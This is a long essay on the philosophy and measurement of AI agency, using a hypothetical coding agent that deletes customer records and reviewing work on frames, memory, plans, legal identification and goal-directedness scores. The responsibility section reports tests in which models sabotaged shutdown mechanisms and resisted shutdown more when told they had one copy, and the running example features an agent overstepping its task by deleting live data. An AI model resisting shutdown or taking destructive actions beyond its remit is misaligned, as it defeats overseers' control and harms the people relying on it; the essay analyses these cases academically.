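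Responsibility is harder to treat in this way. Chai and Railton point out that the law already holds corporations to account without supposing that they have a unified mind or moral feelings. They argue that it is enough that corporations pursue goals, can follow or break norms, and respond to benefits and harms, and they think the law could treat AI agents similarly. The coding agent pursues a goal and can break a norm, but it is much less clear what would count as a penalty for it. A fine costs a corporation money that it would otherwise use. The coding agent has no money, and it has shown no sign of wanting to keep anything it would lose by being switched off. Until someone can say what a sanction would take from such a system, the customers would do better to pursue claims against the people who gave it access to their records.

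## Fixing what the system is, and what it remembers

Someone who says that the coding agent deleted the customer records could mean at least six things by "the coding agent". Under most accounts of agency, an assessor has to ask whether the system pursues a task and whether it learns from failure, and the answers depend on which of the six the assessor means.

| Candidate | Does it pursue the invoice fix? | Does it learn from a failed test? |
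|---|---|---|
| The weights, the billions of numbers that training produced | No, the same numbers serve every customer's task | No, they stay fixed |
| One sampled run, from the user's instruction until the context is cleared | Yes, while it lasts | Yes, until it ends |
| The model with its scaffold, before anyone gives it a task | No, but it would pursue whatever task it got | No |
| The run with its memory file, over several sessions | Yes, and it can resume next week | Yes, through its notes |
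| The training process | No, it ended before the bug existed | It learned from other failures by changing the weights |
| The system with its operators | Yes, and it includes the people who wanted the fix | Yes |

Popa's objection that the goals belong to people applies to every candidate except the system that includes its operators, because those people are part of that system. An assessor can also go wrong by combining properties of different candidates. If we credit "the model" with the training process's learning, the memory file's persistence and the human reviewer's power to release code, we describe a highly capable agent that doesn't exist.

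Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for chatbots. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the proposals in *Where is the Mind?*. The hardware is a poor candidate because a server in New York may compute one part of a conversation and a server in Texas the next, while each chip handles several conversations at once. The model is also a poor candidate because it behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts what it does. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore identifies the thing we talk to with a conversation's thread of memory, which can continue even if the company switches models. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to identify it with one model running one conversation, so switching models produces a new individual. They also take seriously the view that the individual is a persona, a character that training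 gives the model and that can reappear in many conversations.

### Four commitments behind a verdict

Choosing a candidate is part of choosing a reference frame, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues use the term in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making four commitments, adapted from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues.

The assessor must draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may belong to the person holding it or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. A thermostat's action is to close a switch if the boundary encloses only its box, but to heat the room if the boundary also includes the boiler. Abel and colleagues cite Nan Jiang's result that even the optimal policy can change with the boundary.

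The assessor must also decide what counts as the source of an action. When a wrecking ball hits a wall, one could say that the wall acts by falling over, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird's wingbeat, by contrast, starts in the bird. To identify the source, Abel and colleagues use a causal test by Kenton and colleagues. Its result depends on which variables the assessor includes. For example, the thermostat seems to start the heating by itself if the assessor leaves out the sleeper who chose 20 degrees, but looks more like a go-between if the sleeper is included.

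Goals are harder, because any behaviour fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Reinforcement learning has an exact version of this problem. The value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If $R$ is zero everywhere, every policy has the value zero, so every policy is optimal. Anything a system does is then a perfect pursuit of that "goal". To exclude such cases, the assessor needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction.

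Finally, the assessor must say which changes count as adaptation. The thermostat follows a fixed rule that turns the heating off when the room warms up. This is adaptation if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The same question arises for a coding agent whose notes change while its weights stay the same.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and a formal proof that agency depends on one, to later work.

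### Ranking frames by what they predict

Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that an assessor has to make choices, but it doesn't follow that those choices are arbitrary, as they also claim. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but that doesn't make speed a matter of opinion. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists have a rule for converting one speed into the other and nobody has one for converting verdicts about agency.

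A weaker remedy is to rank frames by how well they predict. Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, suggest this as a question for further research. The zero reward ranks low because it fits any behavior and so predicts nothing. Some boundaries also allow better predictions than others. Suppose the memory file contains a note that the tax module also reads the discount field and that nobody should edit it. An engineer who counts the notes as part of the system can make a better guess about which file it will edit on Tuesday than one who considers only the weights.

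Treating what looks like one system as more than one agent can also help us predict its behaviour. The forum post *different senses in which two ais can be the same* describes a hypothetical model that developers train with one kind of feedback when it writes code and another when it criticises code. It may be useful to treat the model as two agents if it can tell these situations apart, because its behaviour will then follow a separate pattern in each. Otherwise, the division doesn't help us predict what the model will do.

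If assessors cared only about accuracy, they would keep widening the system's boundary, since adding the user, the office and the rest of the internet can only provide more information. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose view Beckmann and Butlin discuss, look for entities that people can predict from a coherent and relatively simple set of beliefs and desires, without slicing the system too finely. Assessors still have to judge how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and what to predict. The run with its notes is the better unit for forecasting Tuesday's edit, while the model with its scaffold is better for forecasting how the product will treat a thousand new customers. But once assessors have said what they want to predict, evidence can show that they have chosen the wrong frame.

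### Where an AI system keeps what it knows

The coding agent has three places to store information, and some systems have a fourth:

- The weights hold what training left behind, such as the grammar of a programming language. Every user gets the same ones.
- The context window is the text that the model can take into account at a given moment, including the instruction and recent test results.
- External notes, like the memory file, can last for years, but they affect the model's next output only if the scaffold puts them into the context.
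- Continued learning changes the weights after deployment. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026), each simulated person has a small set of extra weights on top of a shared, frozen model. Each life event becomes two training examples, and the system mixes in a sample of earlier events as it learns new ones.

Even the context window is a disputed basis for a lasting individual. Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of generation to the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them at later steps, which creates far more connections than the transcript suggests. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links (8 attention heads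 × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens). However, a computer could delete these stored results and rebuild them from the transcript using the same weights, apart from small rounding differences. The stored results therefore add causal connections but almost no information beyond what the transcript and weights contain, and Birch could reasonably say that the disagreement is about which of these matters.

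External notes can carry almost everything that distinguishes one agent from another. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. In every session, the software around the model inserts a document that sets out Ada's identity, including eleven values, and retrieves relevant notes from earlier sessions. The design does not depend on a particular model, so the developers could replace Claude Sonnet with a different one. Whether Ada would then be the same agent depends on whether an agent is defined by its model's weights or by its notes.

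Storing something is not enough to make it guide a decision. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish two ways in which the parts of an agent's identity, such as its role, goal and constraints, can be present over a stretch of steps. Write $s_j \models g_i$ when part $g_i$ is active at step $j$, meaning that it is present in a way that can affect the next output. Then

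$$\text{occurrence: } \forall i\, \exists j\; (s_j \models g_i) \qquad\qquad \text{co-instantiation: } \exists j\, \forall i\; (s_j \models g_i)$$

Occurrence requires each part to be active at some step, while co-instantiation requires all the parts to be active at the same step. Suppose the coding agent's context contains the goal of fixing invoices at one step, the warning not to break anything else at the next, and the fact that the customer table is live at the step after that. The agent could correctly answer questions about all three without ever having them in context at the same time when it acts.

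Perrier and Bennett propose scoring an agent by the share of stretches that pass each test. Even the stricter score can fail to account for the deleted records, since all three parts might be present together at one step and the deletion might happen at another. An investigator should therefore look at the exact step where the system issued the command. Even if the warning was present at that step, it may not have affected the model's output.

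In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's notes affect its behaviour. They simulated a social network of fifty agents, each with a fixed description of its character and a memory that it wrote itself. They then swapped either the descriptions or the memories between ordinary agents and an added agent with a strongly authoritarian character. Over twenty pairs, either swap moved an agent about 60% of the way towards its donor, the agent whose description or memory it received, on a set of personality measures. Swapping memories moved it slightly further than swapping descriptions. When they swapped both the memories and the conversation state of two agents and restarted the simulation, each agent behaved like its donor from the next turn.

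Two shifts of 60% add up to more than the whole distance, so the effects of the description and the memory must partly overlap. This makes sense, because an authoritarian character will write authoritarian notes. All twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian agent and the same underlying model, so the figure may not hold for a coding agent. Still, Alisch and colleagues warn that a safety constraint that held at deployment may weaken as memories build up. A company that tests its coding agent with an empty memory file has tested the model with its scaffold, but its customers will use the agent with the memories it has built up.

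### When pursuing a goal takes memory

A system that can see everything relevant may not need to remember anything. Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier events make no difference to what comes next:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

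Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, cite the standard result that every MDP has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. It is

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

where $V^*(s')$ is the highest expected value obtainable from the next state $s'$. The history appears nowhere in this formula. A perfect player of noughts and crosses needs only the board. Bent's requirement that an agent keep a lasting representation of its environment is therefore too strict as a general condition for pursuing a goal.

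At 20 degrees, the thermostat's reading doesn't determine whether it heats, because it stays on or off until the reading passes 19.5 or 20.5. Whether it heats also depends on the position of its switch. The thermostat has no memory if we count the switch as part of the state it observes, and one bit of memory if we count the switch as internal.

The mathematical result shows that a good policy exists, but the system may not have it yet. A system that must find the policy by trial and error has to retain what it learns, in its weights or elsewhere.

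Memory also becomes necessary when the system sees only part of the state. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in the invoice function or the tax module, both faults produce the same error message, and the scaffold undoes every failed edit. A coding agent with no memory that always responds to that message by editing the invoice function will never fix a bug in the tax module. An agent with no memory that chooses at random each time needs two attempts on average. An agent that remembers its failed attempt needs 1.5 on average and never more than two.

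### Bratman on plans and commitment

Remembering a fact is different from sticking to a decision. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* rejects the view, which Davidson once held, that intentions are only beliefs and desires, because people are "planning creatures" who often settle in advance what they will do.

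Someone who intends to cook for friends on Friday has to work out what to buy, and will turn down a concert that evening. In Bratman's work on the stability of intentions, an intention has both these roles, raising problems about means and filtering out conflicting options. Intentions also tend not to be reconsidered, so the cook does not decide afresh every morning whether to hold the dinner. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applies the theory to the design of artificial agents, where a plan limits how much further reasoning an agent with limited resources has to do. Commitments can therefore be useful even to a system that sees the full state, if it lacks the resources to recalculate everything at each step.

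Suppose the coding agent decides in its first hour to change the invoice function and leave a shared table of discounts alone. If the scaffold then clears the context, the memory file has to preserve that decision, or the agent may reconsider it and end up with half of each solution. A line in the file that begins "Plan:" counts as an intention only if it guides the agent's later choices, for example by leading it to pass over an easy edit to the discount table.

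The system must also be able to abandon its plan. *Proactive AI* (2026), which concerns assistants that schedule future messages, draws on this tradition to argue that plans must be both persistent and revisable. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures commitment by scoring the agent's intention. An agent is committed if the score stays high from some point on and falls substantially only when the agent believes that it has reached the goal or no longer can. The thermostat is persistent, but it cannot abandon its goal, so it would keep heating a bedroom that could never reach the set temperature.

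### Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil: history as a condition of agency

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, make memory part of a threshold that every agent must meet. In their model, three things always influence an agent's actions and goals:

- its accessible history, meaning what this individual has learned and achieved;
- its adaptive repertoire, the ways it can interact with the world, which it can extend;
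- its external environment.

The agent's actions and goals must change these in turn. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack everything else it finds.

By this standard, a plain language model is not an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil regard Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to plan and run real chemistry experiments, as closer to a tool, because it had a fixed set of four tools and returned to the same state after each experiment. They are more impressed by the "generative agents" of Park and colleagues (2023), characters in a simulated town who store their experiences, reflect on them and change their plans, for example when another character invites them to a party. Within the simulation, these characters fit the model. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that a system with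 this kind of memory and Coscientist's access to the real world could be a real agent.

The coding agent comes close to that combination. It keeps notes, works on real files and can write new scripts for itself. Judging by one night's work, though, it doesn't form new goals of its own. If it noted that the tests were slow and later began speeding them up without being asked, it would have a better claim.

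Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil support their model partly with a finding by Park and colleagues, whose simulated characters became less believable when they could no longer reflect or plan. This is evidence about what makes a character convincing, and a convincing character need not be an agent. Requiring a changing history also seems too strong, since a patient who can no longer form new memories still makes tea on purpose. An agent's history may matter more to which individual it is than to whether it is an agent. Even then, an AI system's history is easy to falsify, since anyone with access to the memory file can add events that never happened.

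### What persistence adds to responsibility

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) separates two tasks the law faces when an AI system causes harm. One is "thin" identification, which connects the action to a responsible human. In the case of the deleted records, this requires a record of who deployed the system and gave it access, and it works even if the run ended seconds later. Thin identification is harder when several systems share the work. Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while companies now combine agents from different developers.

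"Thick" identification picks out an AI agent with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can give it incentives directly. Arbel and colleagues explain the need for it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty. If each twin values the other's success as much as her own, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. Identifying the agent is much harder with AI systems, because they can copy themselves, work in swarms, replace their parts gradually and disappear when a task ends.

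A penalty can deter a system even if the system will not remember its offence. A run whose goal is for users to keep its invoice fix has a reason to obey a rule if breaking it would lead them to reject the fix. The goal, or at least something the present run is aiming for, has to last. Memory matters more for learning from a penalty, since a new run without the notes would start with no more knowledge than the old one did.

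The choice of candidate also affects what a company can usefully promise a system. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will not reassure a system whose goals belong to one conversation. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies, but the threat of never running again might have had the same effect without any mention of copies.

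As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, so a court would have something to take away. They expect the AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because a careless manager could lose the company's resources. They expect competition to then remove badly run A-corps. This is a prediction about institutions that don't yet exist. The threat of losing resources would also do little to deter a coding agent that cared only about finishing tonight's fix, not whether the company could afford to run it tomorrow.

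## Comparing the agent description with a simpler one

Suppose an assessor has decided to judge the run together with its memory file. As before, the assessor can predict that the coding agent will revise an edit that makes a tax test fail, by assuming its goal is to fix the bug without breaking anything else. But a rule that involves no goal, such as "after a failed test, edit the same file again", might give the same prediction. Under the intentional stance, describing a system in terms of goals is justified by how well the description predicts its behavior, so it matters whether it predicts better than a simpler description. Researchers have proposed two ways of calculating this, one comparing goals with fixed rules and the other comparing them with random guessing.

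### Agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg use a small grid to demonstrate the comparison with rules. The experimenter chooses a path for a triangle, which moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. An observer who sees only the path calculates the probability that the triangle is an agent, which here just means that it moves to reach one of the balloons.

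In the alternative description, the triangle is a device that reacts to the cell in front of it and to its own last move. The cell can be a wall, empty, or one of four balloons, so there are 24 possible situations, and a device has a probability for each of the four moves in each situation. The observer doesn't know which device the triangle is, and so averages over all of them. This makes a move more probable if the triangle has often made it in the same situation. If the triangle has been in a situation $n$ times and moved left on $k$ of them, the probability of another left move is $(k+1)/(n+4)$. That is 1/4 at the start, 2/5 after one left move and 3/6 after two.

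For the agent description, the observer works out the best moves towards each balloon. An agent trying to reach a given balloon makes one of the best moves towards it with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$. The observer averages over every value of $\varepsilon$, because the agent may be more or less competent, and then over the four balloons.

Each average assigns a probability to the whole path, $M_d$ for devices and $M_g$ for agents. If the observer starts by thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

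$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{\tfrac12 M_g}{\tfrac12 M_g + \tfrac12 M_d} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{L_g - L_d}}$$

where $L = -\ln M$ is the negative log likelihood. A lower $L$ means that the description made the path less surprising.

| Path | Device, $L_d$ | Agent, $L_g$ | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
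| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

For the straight path, the difference is 6.85 and the probability of an agent is $1/(1+e^{-6.85})$, or 0.999. The third path shows that an agent can be quite inefficient and still be recognizable. Habit easily explains the circles, and the balloons don't help. Guessing each move with probability 1/4 would give $25 \times \ln 4 = 34.7$, which is better than the result from the agent description.

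The random path gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. This is misleading, because guessing would score $100 \times \ln 4 = 138.6$ and beat both descriptions. The calculation assumes that every path comes from an agent or a device, so the two probabilities add up to 1 even when neither description explains the path. An assessor who uses this method should check that the more probable description also beats guessing.

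### How the priors affect the verdict

The observer's starting odds matter only when the evidence is weak. Someone who began 92% sure that each triangle was an agent would end up undecided about the randomly moving one but practically certain that the circling one was a device.

The prior over goals can matter far more. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to a different one. If an agent has to keep the same goal, the device description scores 64.5 and the agent description 92.1, so the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If agents can change their goals, the agent description of the same path scores 30.3, and the odds are about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent.

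It seems sensible to allow for changes of goal, since people change their minds. But if goals can change freely, any path could be described as a series of very brief goals. *Agents and Devices* limits this by giving a change of goal at step $t$ a probability of only $1/(t+1)$. An assessor of the coding agent also has to choose how readily to allow changes of goal. If the agent fixes the bug and then starts speeding up slow tests, it will look erratic to an assessor who considers only the goal in the user's instructions.

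The devices also need a prior. The grid has only 24 situations, but a general method should consider every device that a computer could simulate, and favour simple ones by giving a device whose program is $\ell$ bits long a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. One of those programs contains a goal and works out how to reach it, so the device description can never do worse than the agent description by more than the fixed number of bits needed to write that planner. One could also penalize programs that take a long time to run, as planners do. But if the agent description isn't penalized for its planning time, almost everything may look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. This is reasonable, but we can't determine how heavy the penalty should be by observing the system.

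The right penalty for a description's complexity may depend on who is observing. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead, by turning a board position directly into a move. A person would find "it wants to win" far more useful than a list of the network's weights, but a computer that could run those weights would have no use for the goal. For the thermostat, the rule and the goal are about equally short and predict the same switching, so the calculation barely changes the odds between them.

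### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better a goal predicts its decisions than random guessing does. They call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities over the available actions.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. It sees a piece of cheese on the left or the right and moves one way or the other. The assessor proposes a utility function, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, the assessor finds the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of imaginary cheese-seekers, from hopeless to perfect, with no further assumptions about how they behave. The assessor then picks the one that best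 predicts the real mouse and subtracts the score of a random guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of imaginary policies, $D$ is a decision with $|D|$ options, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes that decision.

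Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. An imaginary cheese-seeker does so with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, where $\beta$ measures how rational it is. This equals 0.8 when $\beta = \ln 2$, and the average utility is then $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. (The paper labels this policy 0.8, which is the probability, not the utility.) The average log probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. A random guess gets $\ln \tfrac12 = -0.69$. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69.

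The score also measures how quickly evidence for the goal builds up. Over twenty trials, 0.19 nats a trial adds up to odds of nearly 50 to 1 that the mouse is seeking cheese rather than moving at random. But MEG compares the goal only with random behaviour, and not with simpler rules such as "go towards the smell", which would predict the mouse's behaviour just as well. A thermostat that always heats a cold room scores close to the maximum for wanting the room warm, even though the comparison with devices favours neither description. A high MEG therefore shows that a system's behaviour suits a goal, but not that we need the goal to explain it.

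MEG doesn't change if one doubles the utility or adds a constant to it, which is right because neither alters what the mouse would prefer. A less careful method would give a mouse that always succeeds a better fit for cheese worth 2 than for cheese worth 1. MEG is zero for anything the system can't affect. An assessor can also stop watching at some point. If the mouse's moves can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the mouse must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. For the same reason, an assessor can't tell from the score whether the mouse wants tomorrow's state for its own sake or only as a means.

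### Choosing what the goal could be about

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in the top right corner, a cliff along the top row, and wind that sometimes blows the walker towards the cliff. They used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal. They scored each policy against the actual reward, and then against the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find for the behaviour.

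| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The middle column mostly falls because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the walker was pursuing the goal. The right-hand column stays high because the walker always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to reach those squares. In the first row, the utility function found by the search scored lower than the actual reward, which suggests that the search missed the best one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search gives only a lower bound.

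In another test, they mixed random moves into the policy. When one move in ten was random, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward but 26.1 for the best utility found. When nine in ten were random, both scores were close to zero. These small demonstrations ran on a laptop, and calculating MEG for a large system may not be feasible. The calculation also requires running different policies in the system's environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough.

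The score depends heavily on what the candidate goals can be about. If the mouse is looking for water and nobody measured water, its score will be misleadingly low. If the goals can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it perfectly achieves the goal of taking the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there is little point in scoring a language model against goals about the text it outputs.

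This would be uninformative because a language model turns raw scores into probabilities with the same formula that an imaginary cheese-seeker uses to turn utilities into probabilities. If we treat the raw scores as utilities, the fit is perfect for any model, and MEG only measures how concentrated the probabilities are. In the earlier customer-support example with four possible actions, MEG would be 0.91 nats at temperature 0.5 and 0.15 nats at temperature 2, so the operator could make the system six times as "goal-directed" by lowering the temperature. Scoring the coding agent on whether the invoice tests pass would be much more informative, since it has to change the files to make them pass.

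### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to MEG and similar measures. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good for pursuing cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. They make the same point with a stone that cannot move, and with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

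MacDermott and colleagues had already answered most of this objection, because MEG is zero when the system can't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example. They reply that when the cheese is missing, zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. But a zero there means only that nothing the mouse does is evidence that it wants cheese, so this is an odd way to read it. Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure what MEG implies about the black hole, but by definition it is zero there too. Every policy earns the same utility, so the only imaginary policy is the random one, which can't predict behaviour better than a random guess.

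The missing cheese does point to a real problem, though. Suppose the user was mistaken and the invoice function has no bug. The coding agent might still spend all night searching for one, methodically and apparently with purpose. Nothing it does can affect whether the bug gets fixed, so its MEG for that goal is zero. This happens because MEG depends on the actual world, even though purposeful behaviour depends on how the system represents the world. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) deals with this by attributing a goal and a believed environment together, so that a system can count as pursuing something that doesn't exist.

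Rajcic and Søgaard also complain that MEG confuses having a goal with being able to achieve it. They acknowledge that a later measure by Everitt and colleagues, described below, could deal with this.

Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow, and a coding agent might want to fix the bug or to make the tests pass. When two possible goals lead to the same behaviour, they get the same score. An assessor can distinguish any two by arranging a situation where they would lead to different behaviour, but there are always more candidates than anyone could test. MacDermott and colleagues had conceded much of this when they described MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

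Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the first will do, so the calculations quickly become unmanageable. One could treat the other mouse as part of the environment and hold its policy fixed while scoring the first. That would work for a coding agent whose reviewer applies the same standards every day, but not for two systems that are bargaining and adjusting to each other, so the objection still applies to them.

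They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well a system fits a particular formal model. The creators of both measures would probably agree with much of this. *Agents and Devices* calls its result a subjective probability. But, as with the choice of a frame, being subjective doesn't make the result arbitrary, and a proposed goal can still get a very low score.

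Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without first defining the systems' goals. This is a good way to find unexpected behaviour, but an observer still has to decide what a system is persisting at, which raises the question of granularity again.

### Behaviour does not determine a goal

There is a more general reason why observation can't settle what a system wants. Behaviour comes from a goal together with some way of pursuing it, and we see only the result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the way of pursuing it a planner, meaning a function $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. They prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function at all, there is a planner with

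$$p(R) = \pi$$

The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The result holds even for an observer who knows the whole policy. The coding agent might want correct invoices and be good at producing them, or it might want wrong invoices and always choose the option that is worst by its own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes very little extra code, so the perverse coding agent is about as simple as the sensible one. Other explanations are likely to be simpler than either. For example, the system might have no preferences and a planner that just outputs its policy, or it might be rewarded at each step for doing exactly what it does. Their argument is only partly formal, since the length of a program depends on the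 programming language, but it would be surprising if a natural choice of language favoured the sensible explanation.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, we therefore have to make assumptions about how rational the system is, and these can't come from observation alone. Both measures make such assumptions. *Agents and Devices* assumes that an agent makes the best move except for occasional random errors, and MEG assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Even so, MEG does not rule out reversed goals. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it, the same as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

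McGregor and colleagues reach a related result without allowing any irrationality. They describe a system as trying to maximize its chance of success in the environment it believes it is in. They show that every system fits some such description, though it may be trivial, and usually fits many. They also show that a description can make one policy the only optimal one exactly when that policy is deterministic. Choosing at random between two actions is optimal only if they are equally good, and then always choosing the first is optimal too. A goal of this kind might therefore explain why a language model never proposes deleting the invoice function, but not why it picks one wording 64% of the time. For systems with limited memory, however, the only optimal policy can be random.

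If all these explanations lead to the same policy, an engineer who only wants to predict that policy can use whichever is easiest. The differences matter to someone who wants to know whether the system shares our aims, or what it will do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that the second question can be unanswerable even if we know the goal. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. It now has to treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different beliefs about the causes of the disease fit everything the AI has done and seen. The following chances of a good result can be worked out from their equations:

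| Treatment | Present patients, either belief | With the drug, first belief | With the drug, second belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI should stay with treatment B if it holds the first belief and switch to A if it holds the second, but we can't tell from its record which it holds. Bellot and colleagues also prove that in some other cases, past behaviour is enough to rule out certain decisions. An assessor may therefore be able to show that a system won't do a particular dangerous thing without being able to predict what it will do.

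### Applications to language models

Early attempts to apply these ideas to language models changed them considerably. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimizing a reward than from chance. In small artificial environments, they could generate both kinds of policy and train a classifier to tell them apart. For the language model Llama-2-7B, they needed a substitute for these two kinds of policy, so they fine-tuned some copies with feedback on every token and others with feedback on only one token or ten, treating sparse feedback as analogous to a distant goal. They then trained the classifier on the models' internal activations, and it could tell the copies apart even on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the type of training leaves traces in the model, but a model trained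 with sparse feedback isn't necessarily pursuing a goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize both *Agents and Devices* and MEG for mixing up goal-directedness with ability. A clumsy system may be trying as hard as it can. They instead measure how much of its ability a system uses:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

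In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks any number of times with an inaccurate ruler. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only task. From this, they calculated how tall its towers should be if it took the same care. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, careful ones would average 17 cm, and the model's average 16 cm. The model then scores 0.5, because its average is halfway between the other two.

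They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most did not make full use of their abilities, and every one took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went on with the task after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in much the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them.

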